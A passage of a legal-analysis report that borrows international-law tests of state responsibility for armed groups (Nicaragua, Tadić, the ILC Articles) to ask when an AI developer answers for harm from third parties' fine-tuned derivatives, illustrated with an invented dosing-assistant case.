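# When an AI developer is responsible for harm done by other people's fine-tuned versions of its model

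## Base models, derivatives and three ways of being responsible

Companies that train large AI models often let other people retrain them. A medical software firm may turn a general chatbot into a tool for summarising patient notes, a hobbyist may remove the same chatbot's safety training, and the original developer may never learn of either. When a retrained version injures someone, a court or regulator has to decide whether the original developer is responsible for the harm, or only whoever changed the model. International law has dealt for longer with the similar question of when a state is responsible for armed groups that it has funded, equipped or praised, but that are not part of its army. International judges have disagreed on the answer. Their rulings do not bind software companies, but they provide tests that judges have already applied to difficult cases.

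### What fine-tuning changes

In this report, a base model is the model as its original developer released it, including everything the developer did to it before release. Engineers often use the term only for a model that has had no training in conversation or safety. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. To set the weights, the developer repeatedly runs text or images through the model, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

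Fine-tuning continues the training on far less data and for a narrower purpose. In supervised fine-tuning, the modifier, meaning the third party that changes the weights, supplies example inputs with the answers it wants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's outputs, and training adjusts the weights to make the preferred kinds of output more likely. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, takes fewer computing resources because the modifier freezes the original weights and trains only a small correction to them. If W is a matrix of weights in the base model, the new version uses W + BA, where B and A are two thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns (about 16.8 million numbers), a correction of rank 8 has 65,536 numbers, or 0.4 per cent as many. The modifier can publish the correction as a separate small file, which anyone can add to the base model.

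A small correction can still change a model's behaviour a great deal. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) describes how a modification can raise risk by improving the model's capabilities or by damaging the original developer's safety features. In its example of damage, a developer trains a model to refuse requests for advice on acquiring chemical weapons, and a modifier then overrides that training. A modifier can raise risk without meaning any harm, since a legitimate improvement may also be useful to a criminal. Most fine-tuning has an ordinary purpose, such as adapting a model for healthcare, and original developers rarely have the staff or specialist knowledge to do all of that work.

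A modifier can fine-tune a model in two ways. If the developer has published the weights for download (open weights), the modifier copies them, trains on its own or rented machines, and may publish the result. The original developer cannot recall the copies and may not know that they exist. In hosted fine-tuning, the modifier sends its training examples to the original developer, which trains and runs the modified model on its own servers. The modifier and its customers use the model over the internet, and the weights never leave those servers. Both methods can produce much the same model, but the original developer can shut it down only if it hosts it.

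People also customise models without training them. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning* (2025), rank the methods by how much they customise the model. A derivative is a model made by further training a base model or otherwise altering its weights, so most of the methods they rank do not produce one.

| Method, from low to high customisation | What the customiser changes | Derivative? |
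|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The wording of the input | No |
| Adjusting settings such as "temperature" | How random the outputs are | No |
| Retrieval-augmented generation | The documents the model draws on when it answers | No |
| Custom GPTs | Prompts and documents together, through a platform's own tools | No |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a trained correction to them | Yes |
| Distillation | Nothing in the original; a smaller model learns to imitate it | Not of the imitated model |

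Distillation is hard to classify. It sits at the top of the scale because the customiser ends up with a separate model, but the teacher model's weights are unchanged. If the smaller model started from another model's published weights, it is a derivative of that model. The lower rows are a warning about where the boundary lies, because a firm can make an unmodified model dangerous by feeding it out-of-date maintenance manuals, one of the failures that Hacker and Holweg consider. Williams and colleagues use "downstream developer" for anyone who modifies a model, including by scaffolding, which means building software around it. Their category is broader than that of modifiers.

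Hacker and Holweg argue that the base developer and the customiser jointly produce any output of a customised model, however it was customised. They also suggest a way to separate the two contributions. If someone has kept an unmodified copy of the base model, investigators can give both versions the same input and check whether the original also produces the harmful output. If the base model behaves well under standard tests, they think it reasonable to attribute the fault to the customiser.

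This comparison is a sensible test of where a fault came from, but it is less good at settling who should answer for it. A base model might pass every test as released and still have safety training so shallow that a few hours of innocent fine-tuning remove it. The comparison would then clear a developer who may have been careless. It also ignores what the developer did while the modifier was at work, so a developer who planned the modification would get the same result as one who never heard of it.

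### Attribution and breach

The law of state responsibility deals with those two matters separately. Its standard text is a set of articles with commentary that the International Law Commission (2007), the United Nations body charged with codifying international law, adopted in 2001. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when an action or omission is attributable to it and breaches one of its international obligations.

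Attribution means treating one party's act as legally the act of another. A state can act only through people, so the law has to say which people's acts count as the state's. The Commission based the rules on legal criteria, not on "the mere recognition of a link of factual causality". It noted that in theory the conduct of every person and company connected with a state by nationality, residence or incorporation could be attributed to it. International law avoids this, partly to confine responsibility to what the state does as an organisation and partly to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. The conduct of private persons is therefore not, as such, the conduct of the state.

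Anyone who writes rules for AI models faces the same choice. Every derivative has a causal link to its base model, because it would not exist without that model. If that link were enough to establish responsibility, the developer of a widely downloaded model would be responsible for everything anyone trained it to do.

Whether an act is attributable to a state is a separate question from whether the act breached an obligation. The Articles do not set out states' obligations, which come from treaties and custom. Even the need for damage or fault depends on the obligation in question. For example, a state that has promised by treaty to enact a law breaks the promise by failing to enact it, even if nobody suffers a loss. The sentence "the developer is responsible for the derivative" can therefore mean either that the modifier's conduct counts as the developer's own or that the developer broke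 some duty of its own in connection with the derivative, and the two claims need quite different evidence.

### Three routes to responsibility

One way to be responsible is through attribution, which means that someone else's conduct counts as one's own. The main rule for private persons is Article 8, which makes a state responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. The instructions or control must relate to the wrongful conduct itself. The International Court of Justice calls this requirement "effective control", and another tribunal has loosened it. Under Article 11, a state is also responsible for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own. Once a court attributes the conduct to the state and finds that it breached one of the state's obligations, the state owes full reparation for the injury, just as if its own officials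 had acted.

The duty of full reparation can make one party liable for damage that others partly caused. In the *Zafiro* claim, which Britain brought against the United States over damaged property, the tribunal found that the crew of the *Zafiro* had done a substantial part of the damage and that Filipino insurgents had done a considerable part that nobody could measure. It held the United States liable for the whole but refused to award interest. In effect, the United States had to show which damage was not its own, and it could not. A developer and a modifier whose training jointly produced a harmful answer are in a comparable position, so both have a practical reason to keep an unmodified copy of the model, as Hacker and Holweg recommend.

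Article 16 covers knowing assistance. A state that helps another state commit a wrongful act is responsible for helping if it knows the circumstances that make the act wrongful and the act would also have been wrongful had the helper done it. The International Law Commission's commentary adds the stricter condition that the helper must have intended to facilitate the act. It also notes that a state giving material or financial aid does not normally assume the risk that the recipient will use it unlawfully. The help must have contributed significantly to the act, but it need not have been essential.

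The helper's responsibility depends on its own conduct. If the wrongful act would clearly have happened anyway, the helper does not have to compensate for the act itself. If the act could not have happened without the help, the injury can be attributed to both the helper and the state it helped. By contrast, a state that directs and controls another in committing the wrong is responsible for the act itself under Article 17.

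An actor can be responsible for failing to prevent harm if it had a duty to prevent it, even if it neither controlled nor helped whoever caused the harm. In 1923 gunmen on Greek territory killed the chairman and several members of an international commission that was marking out the border between Greece and Albania. The League of Nations consulted a panel of jurists, which replied that a state is responsible for a political crime of this kind only if it neglected to take all reasonable measures to prevent it and to pursue the criminals. In such a case the state's wrong is its own neglect, and the murder remains the gunmen's act.

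A party that merely stood by will often owe less, because its omission caused less, but the reduction is not automatic. In the Corfu Channel case, British ships struck mines in Albanian waters. Albania had not laid the mines, but the International Court held it responsible because it knew, or must have known, that they were there and gave no warning. Britain recovered the full amount of its claim. The Commission based its general position on this and similar decisions: a concurrent cause does not reduce what a responsible state owes, unless part of the injury is separable or the victim was also at fault.

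The remedies therefore differ in more than the size of the payment. Depending on the route, the claimant must connect the injury to the act itself, to the help, or to the missing precaution. A wrongdoer must also stop the wrong as well as pay for it. A party that answers for the act must end it, a helper must withdraw the help, and a party that failed to prevent the harm must start taking precautions. Hacker and Holweg reach something close to the Corfu Channel duty by different reasoning. They hold that a base developer generally should not be liable for risks that arise solely from how others apply its model, unless it failed to give adequate instructions or warnings about known limitations.

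On all of these routes, one party's responsibility adds to another's rather than replacing it. A state's responsibility for assisting or directing another does not release the state that acted, and individuals may be responsible for their own crimes alongside the state they served. An injured state may bring a claim against each responsible state, but it cannot recover more than its loss, and a state that pays may have a claim against the others. For an AI developer, the question is therefore usually when it becomes responsible alongside the modifier, not when responsibility "shifts" to it.

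### How far the analogy reaches

The Articles cover only states. The Commission expressly left aside the responsibility of international organisations, individuals and other non-state entities, which would include companies. Article 16 is narrower still, since it concerns one state helping another and would apply to a state's help for an armed group only by extension.

Scholars who have applied this body of law to AI have also focused on the responsibility of states. In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* (2023), Boutin asks when a state answers for breaches of international law that involve its military AI. Boutin argues that attribution depends on human conduct. When a system runs too fast for its operator to make a real difference, the relevant conduct is that of the commanders and officials who chose to deploy it. A state can also commit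 a breach earlier, by developing or buying a system without ensuring that it can comply with the laws of war. Boutin comes closest to discussing the release of a model when considering exports, arguing that a state could be responsible for knowingly transferring AI technology to another state that uses it to violate international law. Boutin discusses private companies mainly as suppliers whose work a state must check and as firms that a state has a duty to regulate.

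*Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, discusses software agents that would follow a government's instructions unless doing so would violate a chosen treaty. It argues that, on an updated reading of the Commission's Articles, the acts of these agents should be attributable to the states that deploy them. It explicitly excludes agents deployed by private actors. Neither work addresses the relationship between a company that trains a model and a company that alters it.

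The comparison with state responsibility also has substantive problems. A state that backs an armed group usually deals with an organisation that has commanders, and can stop funding it, whereas a developer that has published its weights may have no dealings with the people who use them and nothing left to withhold. A company's duties also come from national statutes, contracts and the law of negligence, which vary from place to place. The Commission itself warned against carrying concepts such as "joint and several" liability directly from national law into international law, and there is no reason to think that borrowing in the other direction is safer.

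Attribution applies to the modifier's conduct in deciding to train, test and release a derivative, not to the derivative's output. Boutin shows that the law of state responsibility recognises only the conduct of human beings, alone or in groups. Keeping to this rule avoids having to treat a model as somebody's agent.

The comparison is still useful despite those limits. Both fields start from the default that independent people are responsible for their own actions, and both must decide which links between parties are strong enough to displace it. The judgments on armed groups discuss such links in unusual detail, distinguishing between money, weapons, planning and praise after the event, and a developer's dealings with modifiers vary by similar degrees. The Articles also have some common ground with national law, despite the warning about analogies. The Commission supported its position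 on concurrent causes by pointing out that national legal systems generally require a person whose wrong was one cause of an injury to pay for all of it, even if someone else was also a cause. Where a test from state responsibility gives an odd result for companies, we can learn from the result which assumption about states the test relied on.

### Aster and Brook

An invented case makes the tests easier to compare. Aster, a large AI company, trains a general-purpose base model using 5×10^25 arithmetic operations, a common measure of the computing used in training. Brook, a small medical software firm, fine-tunes that model with a further 10^22 operations and sells the result to clinics as an assistant for calculating medicine doses. Brook's fine-tuning takes 0.02 per cent as much computing as Aster's training, and some AI laws use such figures to decide who counts as the maker of a model.

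Brook does not properly test its assistant on patients with weak kidneys, who often need smaller doses. The assistant recommends a normal dose for such a patient, the clinic follows the recommendation, and the patient suffers lasting harm. Given the same question, Aster's unmodified model tells the user to check with a pharmacist, but Brook's training removed that behavior. Brook is clearly at fault, and comparing the two versions suggests that its modification caused the error. This leaves open whether Aster is also responsible, and if so, for what.

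In the download variant, Aster published the weights and Brook took a copy. The two companies have never been in contact, and Aster learns of the assistant from a newspaper report about the patient. Aster made the harm possible by making the tool. Any case against Aster would have to rest on the release itself, for instance the lack of a warning.

In the assistance variant, Aster's engineers also spend several weeks with Brook, help choose the training examples and repair a failed training run. They know that the product will recommend doses. Aster's responsibility depends a good deal on whether they also know that Brook has skipped the tests on kidney patients, because they could know about the project without knowing what makes it wrongful.

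In the hosting variant, Brook orders the fine-tuning through Aster's service. The weights stay on Aster's servers, which produce every dose recommendation. Aster could shut the assistant down within minutes, but it has never intervened because nobody there has looked at what the assistant does.

The advertising variant begins with a plain download of Aster's model, and Aster provides no help or hosting. After the assistant goes on sale, Aster features it on its website as proof of what its model can do in medicine, and leaves the page up after the first reports of wrong doses. Aster had no part in making the assistant and has only endorsed it publicly.

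## Nicaragua v. United States: heavy support without control

In 1984 Nicaragua sued the United States for backing the contras, armed groups that were fighting the Nicaraguan government. The effective control test comes from the International Court of Justice's ruling in that case, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986). Nicaragua argued that the contras were mercenaries whom Washington recruited, organised, paid and commanded, so everything they did was an act of the United States. The Court rejected that argument but still held that the United States owed reparation for breaking its own obligations. A developer that gives a modifier a great deal of help could similarly be responsible for its own breaches without being responsible for everything the modifier does.

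The United States withdrew from the case in January 1985, after the International Court of Justice had ruled that it had jurisdiction. The United States therefore called no witnesses and did not cross-examine Nicaragua's. The Court had to piece the facts together from sources such as congressional records, official American statements and an affidavit by Edgar Chamorro, a former political leader of the FDN, one of the two main contra groups.

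### Money, rifles and aircraft

Some Nicaraguans had taken up arms before any American help arrived. Nicaragua's vice-minister of the interior described them as a few small, poorly armed bands, mostly former soldiers of the fallen Somoza government, who stole cattle and killed civilians near the border. The United States then began funding them. Press reports put the CIA's first budget in 1981 at $19.5 million, with another $19 million late that year. Congress allowed up to $24 million for fiscal year 1984. The contras reportedly grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

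According to Chamorro, the CIA supplied the FDN with assault rifles, mortars, ammunition and food, and paid its directors a salary. Argentine officers on the CIA's payroll trained the fighters at first, and CIA staff gradually replaced them. The agency passed on intelligence about Nicaraguan troop movements and provided small aircraft for reconnaissance and supply drops. It also chose or approved the FDN's leaders. Chamorro wrote that the CIA gave the group orders, some quite detailed. In 1983 it told the fighters not to destroy farms and crops, and in 1984 it told them to do so.

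The Court accepted much of this. It found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, and that the contras had planned a number of operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. It was not satisfied that the United States had created the contras or devised all of their strategy. Nicaragua's lawyers had pointed out that new American funds preceded every contra offensive. The Court replied that the contras may well have had to wait for the money before attacking, but that this did not show that the United States had paid to set off a particular offensive or had planned it. Similarly, if a wave of derivatives follows each of a developer's new base models, the timing shows that modifiers needed the model, but not that the developer planned what they did with it.

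### Operations that were American acts

In early 1984 mines exploded in and around three Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua claimed that they destroyed or damaged 12 vessels, wounded 14 people and killed two. Chamorro said that a CIA official told him to announce that the FDN was responsible, although it had played no part. The International Court of Justice found that the American president had authorised a government agency to lay the mines. It also found that people paid by the agency had laid them on its instructions, while American agents supervised them and provided logistical support. The CIA reportedly called these recruits "Unilaterally Controlled Latino Assets".

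Similar crews attacked oil installations, ports and a naval base, using speedboats and guns that the United States supplied. The Court found no proof that American military personnel had taken a direct part in the attacks. It still attributed them to the United States because American agents had helped plan, direct and support them.

ARDE, the other main contra group, claimed responsibility for an air raid on Managua's airport in September 1983. According to a press report, it had bought the aircraft from the CIA. The Court found no evidence that the CIA had planned the raid or that any American personnel or recruits had been involved, so it did not attribute the raid to the United States. It did attribute the attacks on the oil installations to the United States, because the United States had planned and directed them, but the reported sale of the aircraft was not enough to make the airport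 raid an American act.

A contractor paid by an AI developer to build a particular derivative to the developer's specification is like the minelayers, even if the contractor releases the model under its own name. A firm that has only acquired the weights is more like ARDE.

### Abuses by the contras

Nicaragua also accused the contras of killing prisoners and civilians, and of torture, rape and kidnapping. It wanted the Court to treat these as acts of the United States too. The Court considered two grounds for doing so and found Nicaragua's evidence insufficient on both.

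One way to hold the United States responsible for the contras' offences was to show what lawyers now call complete dependence. The contras would have had to depend on the United States so heavily, and the United States to control them so fully, that it would be right to treat them as an organ of the American government. All their offences would then have counted as American acts, without anyone having to trace each one to an order.

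A congressional committee reported in 1983 that the contras were an independent force, and that the United States could control them only by stopping its aid. The Court observed that this showed the potential for control, given how much the contras needed the aid. However, it found no clear evidence that the United States had exercised so much control "in all fields" that the contras were acting on its behalf.

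Congress stopped authorising military aid from 1 October 1984, and the contras went on fighting. The Court relied on this when it concluded that American aid had been crucial to them but that the evidence did not prove they depended on it completely. The cutoff was an imperfect test of dependence because Congress still allowed intelligence sharing and later voted $27 million for food, clothing, medicine and other humanitarian aid. Private Americans were also sending support, some of it apparently military. The contras presumably still had the rifles and training they had already received, but the Court did not discuss this at that point in its judgment.

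The Court also accepted that the contras had been completely dependent on the United States in the first years of American aid. This was not enough, because the Court lacked evidence that the United States had used that dependence to devise the contras' strategy and direct their tactics. A claimant who relies on complete dependence must therefore prove both that the group was completely dependent on its backer and that the backer used its resulting power over the group.

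The other way was to show effective control of particular operations rather than of the group as a whole. The Court held that American participation, "even if preponderant or decisive", in financing, organising, training and equipping the contras, selecting their targets and planning their operations was insufficient in itself. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control of the military or paramilitary operations" in which the abuses took place. The Court reasoned that the contras could well have committed such abuses without American control. It therefore did not have to decide whether the abuses had happened.

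This test is very demanding. A state can help choose the targets and plan the operations without being responsible for what follows, probably because a plan to attack a bridge is only weak evidence of who decided to shoot the prisoners afterwards.

The reasoning is also ambiguous in a way that matters for AI. In one sentence the Court looked for proof that the United States had "directed or enforced" the abuses themselves, and in another for control of the operations during which they occurred. A state can control a raid without ordering a murder committed during it. The murder is attributable to the state if control of the raid is enough, but not if the control has to extend to the murder itself.

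An international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later rejected the effective control test as too strict and adopted "overall control", but the International Court of Justice applied effective control again in 2007.

### What the United States answered for in its own right

The International Court of Justice held that the contras remained responsible for their own acts, and the United States for its own conduct towards Nicaragua, including conduct related to what the contras did. The Court's findings on that conduct did not require proof that the United States controlled the contras. By twelve votes to three, it found that training, arming, equipping, financing and supplying the contras breached the duty not to intervene in another state's affairs. Arming and training them also involved a threat or use of force against Nicaragua, but funding alone did not. Strictly humanitarian aid would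 have been lawful if the United States had given it to everyone in need, not just to the contras and their dependents.

The Court also found that the CIA prepared a manual, *Psychological Operations in Guerrilla Warfare*, and supplied it to the FDN in 1983. The manual discouraged indiscriminate violence against civilians, but it also advised fighters to "neutralize" selected judges and officials in front of an assembled crowd, and it discussed the possible need to shoot people who tried to leave a town. Chamorro said that he replaced some of the pages before about 2,000 copies went to FDN members.

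The congressional committee that investigated the manual blamed negligence. It reported that the author had worked without adequate supervision, that most CIA officials had learned of the manual from the news, and that its original purpose was to moderate the contras' behaviour. The Court nevertheless found, by fourteen votes to one, that the United States had encouraged acts contrary to humanitarian law. One reason was that the people responsible for the manual already knew of allegations that the contras were abusing civilians, so they could have foreseen that readers would follow its advice. But the Court found no basis for attributing any resulting abuses to the United States. It left aside a second booklet, on sabotage, because only newspaper reports connected it with the CIA.

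The AI counterpart of the manual would be guidance from the original developer that recommends the harmful modification itself. Suppose that Aster has received complaints about fine-tuned assistants giving wrong doses. It then publishes a tutorial advising medical firms to delete training examples in which the model refers users to a pharmacist, because customers find these answers annoying. Aster would have encouraged something likely to hurt patients. On the Court's reasoning, it would not help Aster that a junior employee wrote the tutorial unsupervised, or that most of the text was about safety. General documentation on how to fine-tune a model would be different, because it does not recommend anything harmful.

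The comparison is incomplete because the United States breached an existing duty not to encourage violations of the minimum rules in the Geneva Conventions, while a claimant against Aster would have to find a similar duty in national law.

### The commentary to Article 8

The International Law Commission's later commentary to Article 8 treats instructions, direction and control as alternatives, so a claimant needs to prove only one. Instructions are the simpler case, in which officials recruit private people to do a job for the state, as they did with the minelayers. The AI equivalent is a developer that commissions a derivative and specifies the harmful feature. If Aster paid Brook to remove the referral to a pharmacist, the removal would count as Aster's act.

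Because the state must be linked to the wrongful conduct itself, the conduct is attributable on the basis of direction or control only if the state directed or controlled the specific operation and the conduct was an integral part of it. Conduct that was only incidental or peripheral to the operation, and that escaped the state's control, is not attributable to the state.

An "operation" in AI development could be a training run, a round of testing or the release of a product. Aster would direct one of these if its staff decided which tests Brook ran or when the assistant went on sale. Urging software firms in general to build medical products would not count. How the operation is defined can decide the case. Brook's fault lay in the testing and release, so directing the training run would make Aster responsible only if training, testing and release formed a single operation.

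According to the commentary, a state is also not responsible for a company's acts just because it founded the company. International law generally treats the company as separate from the state unless someone is using the corporate form for fraud or evasion. For example, a tribunal did not attribute a state-owned oil company's seizure of property to the state, because nobody had proved that the state used its ownership to direct the seizure. Tribunals have attributed a company's acts to the state where the state used its control of the company to achieve a particular result.

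On this reasoning, owning shares in a modifier does not by itself make a developer responsible for the modifier's derivatives. It would be different if Aster used its shares to make Brook launch the assistant before the kidney tests. Creating a base model is a weaker link than founding the modifier would be, since the model is only one of the modifier's tools.

Many developers attach licences or usage policies that forbid certain uses of their models. Whether such a ban protects a developer when a modifier ignores it depends on how much control the developer has. According to the commentary, a state that gives lawful instructions to private people does not generally assume the risk that they will carry out those instructions unlawfully. If they exceed their instructions, the Commission would ask whether the unlawful act was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if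 the state has effective control over them, their acts remain attributable to it even when they ignore particular instructions.

A contract clause requiring tests on kidney patients would therefore help Aster if it had only commissioned the assistant, but not if its managers were running Brook's project day to day. This rule also bears on the ambiguity in the judgment, because it suggests that a party controlling an operation can be responsible for a wrong it had forbidden, if the wrong was an integral part of the operation.

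Article 8 also applies to groups without legal personality, so it would make no difference whether a derivative came from a loose group of online volunteers or a registered company.

### Does a derivative depend completely on its base model?

Nearly all of the ability of Brook's assistant comes from Aster's training, since Brook's fine-tuning added very little. A claimant could argue that the assistant is completely dependent on Aster, and more clearly so than the contras were on the United States, because the contras had a few armed bands before the Americans arrived.

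This argument is flawed because where something came from is different from what it needs to keep going. The United States had potential control over the contras because it could cut off their aid. Once Brook has downloaded the weights, it needs no further supply. If Aster went bankrupt tomorrow, the assistant would still be recommending doses next week. The contras would eventually have run out of ammunition without a new supplier, but weights do not run out, so a downloaded derivative is less dependent on continued supply than the contras were.

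The argument also misapplies the Court's test, which was whether a group of people depended on a state. The corresponding question is whether Brook depends on Aster. Brook has its own staff, money and customers, and it could build its next product on a competitor's model. It may want Aster's future models and bug fixes, but that is at most partial dependence, which the Court found in the contras and held to be insufficient.

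Even if a modifier could not survive without the developer, that dependence alone would not meet the test, because the developer must also have used its power over the modifier. The base model's large contribution is better evidence on other questions, such as whether Aster helped cause the injury or should have made the model harder to alter before releasing it.

### Aster and Brook under the two tests

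| Variant | Complete dependence | Effective control |
|---|---|---|
| Download | No. The assistant works without Aster. | No. The companies have never been in contact. |
| Assistance | No. Brook needed help with one project, and remains a separate business. | Only if Aster directed the work in which the fault arose. |
| Hosting | The assistant depends on Aster completely, but Aster has not used this to control Brook. | No. Nobody at Aster directed the testing or the release. |
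| Advertising | No. The assistant works without Aster. | No. Aster's praise came after Brook had built and released the assistant. |

In the download variant, a claimant might point out that the Court also held the United States responsible for failing to warn ships about the mines. That finding is hard to apply to Aster, because people acting on American instructions had laid the mines, whereas Brook made its own assistant. Aster may still have had a duty to warn people about the base model's limitations, but it would have to come from another source.

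The assistance variant is harder because the engineers' work with Brook resembles the close collaboration between American advisers and the contras. The Court found such collaboration in several operations and still did not attribute the contras' abuses to the United States. But Aster could be more closely involved in the harm if its engineers helped pick the training examples that removed the referral to a pharmacist.

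Helping to choose the examples gave Aster less control than deciding which ones to use would have. If Brook could overrule the engineers, and Brook alone decided to skip the kidney tests and start selling, Aster did not have effective control of the operation that went wrong. Aster would have had effective control if Brook needed its approval to launch and Aster gave that approval knowing that the tests were missing. Without that kind of direction, Aster can be responsible only for its own help, just as the United States was responsible for arming and training the contras.

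Hosting comes closest to complete dependence. Unlike the contras after October 1984, the assistant could not continue if Aster withdrew its support. But Aster has never used this power over Brook, and the Court did not treat the potential for control as control. Similarly, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites scholars who would base each party's obligations on the control it actually exercises, not on contractual fictions.

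Control of a machine is different from control of the people who put it to use, so Aster does not necessarily have effective control just because its own machines produce every dose recommendation. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) draws a similar distinction for cyber operations that states carry out with AI. It treats whose system acted, who deployed it and who commanded the deployment as separate questions. In the hosting variant, the system is Aster's, but Brook decided to offer it to clinics and nobody at Aster told Brook to do so. Aster's failure to look at what the assistant was doing therefore helps it under the effective control test, but could count heavily against it if it had a duty to prevent the harm.

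## The Tadić appeal: overall control and the dispute about it

Thirteen years after the Nicaragua judgment, the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, or ICTY (1999), decided that effective control was the wrong test for organised armed groups. The tribunal was hearing an appeal in the case of one man, Duško Tadić, and could not order any state to pay compensation. But some of the charges depended on which state the Bosnian Serb army was fighting for, so the judges devised a looser test, overall control. Under this test, a state is responsible for the acts of a group that it supports and helps to run, even if it had no part in the particular crime. By analogy, an AI developer that helped plan a modifier's work could be responsible for a harmful decision that the modifier made alone.

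### Whose army attacked Kozarac?

According to the ICTY's notice of the appeal result, prosecutors accused Tadić of taking part in seizing, murdering and mistreating Muslims and Croats in the Prijedor district of Bosnia. Several charges were for grave breaches of the Geneva Conventions. A grave breach can occur only in an international conflict, and civilian victims must generally be in the hands of a state whose nationality they don't hold. Tadić and his victims arguably had the same nationality, so the conflict looked like a civil war.

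The trial judges accepted that the conflict was international until 19 May 1992, when the Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia. The attack on Kozarac, which was central to the case, came on 24 May, by which time the attackers belonged to a new Bosnian Serb army. If that army was acting for Yugoslavia, the conflict was still international and the victims were in a foreign state's hands. The trial judges applied the effective control test, found no proof that Yugoslavia had such control over the army, and acquitted Tadić of the grave breaches.

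The prosecution tried to avoid the law of state responsibility by arguing that a "demonstrable link" between the attackers and Yugoslavia was enough, and the defence conceded that the facts would satisfy such a test. The appeal judges instead started from the Third Geneva Convention, which requires irregular fighters to "belong" to a party to the conflict. They read this as a requirement of control. Humanitarian law has no criteria of its own for how much control is needed, so they turned to the law of state responsibility. They reasoned that the conditions for treating fighters as a state's agents must be the same whether a court is classifying a war or holding a state responsible. Much of the later dispute is about that step. The appeal also led to guilty findings on nine more counts for Tadić, who was already under a 20-year sentence, as the Institute for War and Peace Reporting (IWPR)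 noted.

### More than money and weapons

The appeal judges started from the purpose of attribution, which is to stop a state from acting through private people and then disowning them when they break the law. They saw no reason why attribution should always require the same high degree of control. An organised group has a chain of command, rules and outward signs of authority. Its members normally follow the group instead of acting on their own, so whoever controls the group does not need to order each act.

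The judges compared such a group with a state's own officials, for whom the state is responsible even when they disobey. In the Youmans case of 1926, Mexican soldiers ordered to protect some Americans from a mob took part in killing them. Mexico argued that it was not responsible because the soldiers had disobeyed orders. The claims commission replied that soldiers who loot or injure people are always breaking some rule, so this defence would excuse a state from all such misdeeds.

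To prove overall control, a claimant must show that the state funded, trained or equipped the group, or gave it operational support, and that the state also helped organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Support alone is not enough. The ICTY noted that governments fighting the PLO or the ANC had not held the states that sheltered and aided those movements responsible for what the movements did. But the state need not plan every operation, choose targets or give any order about the crime. A state with overall control is responsible for any misconduct by the group, including acts the state forbade.

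The judges wanted more evidence of control when a state was operating outside its own territory, but thought control might be easier to establish when a neighbouring state was using the group to gain land.

The evidence of Yugoslav control was strong in this case. By early 1992 about 100,000 Yugoslav troops were in Bosnia. Belgrade moved the non-Bosnian soldiers out and brought Bosnian Serb soldiers in from units elsewhere, so that it could appear to withdraw while a large Serb force stayed behind. The new Bosnian Serb army had the same weapons, suppliers and aims as the Yugoslav force it replaced, and largely the same commanders. Judge McDonald, who had dissented at the trial, called its creation a legal fiction. Belgrade continued to pay the officers, and Yugoslav units went on fighting beside them.

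The trial judges looked for orders from Belgrade overriding the local commanders and found none. The appeal judges thought such orders would hardly have been necessary, because the two armies had the same aims. They also warned that if courts took Belgrade's arrangements at face value, other states would learn that they could escape responsibility by reorganising their forces on paper.

The judges treated later events as indirect evidence that Yugoslavia had controlled the Bosnian Serb forces in 1992. In August 1994 Yugoslavia appeared to cut off its support, and the Bosnian Serb leaders soon had little choice but to submit to Yugoslavia. At the 1995 peace talks the Serbian president, Slobodan Milošević, led their joint delegation and had the casting vote. The contras, by contrast, had kept fighting after Congress stopped their military aid.

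### Individuals and loose groups

The ICTY kept a strict rule for individuals and unorganised groups. Even if a state has general authority over them, it is responsible for an act they commit only if it gave them specific instructions to commit it or publicly approved of it afterwards.

Two decisions about the Iranian revolution of 1979 illustrate the difference. In Yeager, revolutionary guards with armbands and rifles forced Americans out of their house. Guards then kept them in a hotel for three days, and other guards took their money at the airport. A claims tribunal held Iran responsible without asking whether anyone had ordered this. In Short, armed revolutionaries told an American to leave the country, and the same tribunal did not hold Iran responsible. It found that Ayatollah Khomeini's anti-American speeches were too general to count as a call for expulsions. The appeal judges explained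 that the outcomes differed because only the guards in Yeager formed an organised body doing official work.

A person without a formal post can also count as a state's agent if they work inside the state's structure in practice. The judges cited the case of Menten, a Dutch civilian who wore a German police uniform and served as an interpreter with a German special unit that killed civilians in Poland. The nearest equivalent in AI is a contractor who works full-time on the developer's team.

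There is an exception for lawful tasks. If a state hires a private detective to protect a diplomat and the detective mistreats the diplomat, the judges thought the state would be responsible because it had requested the work. The International Law Commission was more cautious about holding the state responsible in its later rule on lawful instructions. The difference would matter if Aster commissioned a safe medical assistant and the contractor secretly removed the warnings to save time. Aster would be responsible under the judges' approach, but might not be under the Commission's if the removal clearly went beyond the job.

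### The 2007 rejection and its critics

When Bosnia sued Serbia for genocide, it asked the International Court of Justice to apply the overall control test. The ICJ (2007) refused to use the test for attribution, noting that the tribunal tries individuals and had not needed to rule on state responsibility. It said the test might well be suitable for deciding whether a conflict is international, but took no position on that. A state can be involved deeply enough in a war to make it international without being responsible for every crime committed in it, so the two questions do not logically require the same test.

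The Court objected mainly that a state is responsible only for its own conduct. In its view, overall control stretched the connection between that conduct and the wrong "almost to breaking point". Bosnia also argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, so the Court should assess control over the whole campaign. The Court rejected this argument too and required proof of instructions or effective control for each operation.

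The Tadić judges treated the officers' pay from Belgrade as a sign of control. But the ICJ, considering the situation in 1995, held that this pay did not make the officers part of the Yugoslav state, because the Bosnian Serb authorities appointed them and presumably gave them their orders.

Cassese (2007), one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, defended the overall control test in *The Nicaragua and Tadić Tests Revisited in Light of the ICJ Judgment*. He complained that the Court had never shown where the effective control test came from. He said the 1986 judgment cited no state practice for it, the Commission then relied on that judgment, and the Court in 2007 relied on both. He also thought it irrelevant that the tribunal was a criminal court, since international courts often have to apply rules from outside their own field. In his view, critics would have to show that actual practice did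 not support overall control.

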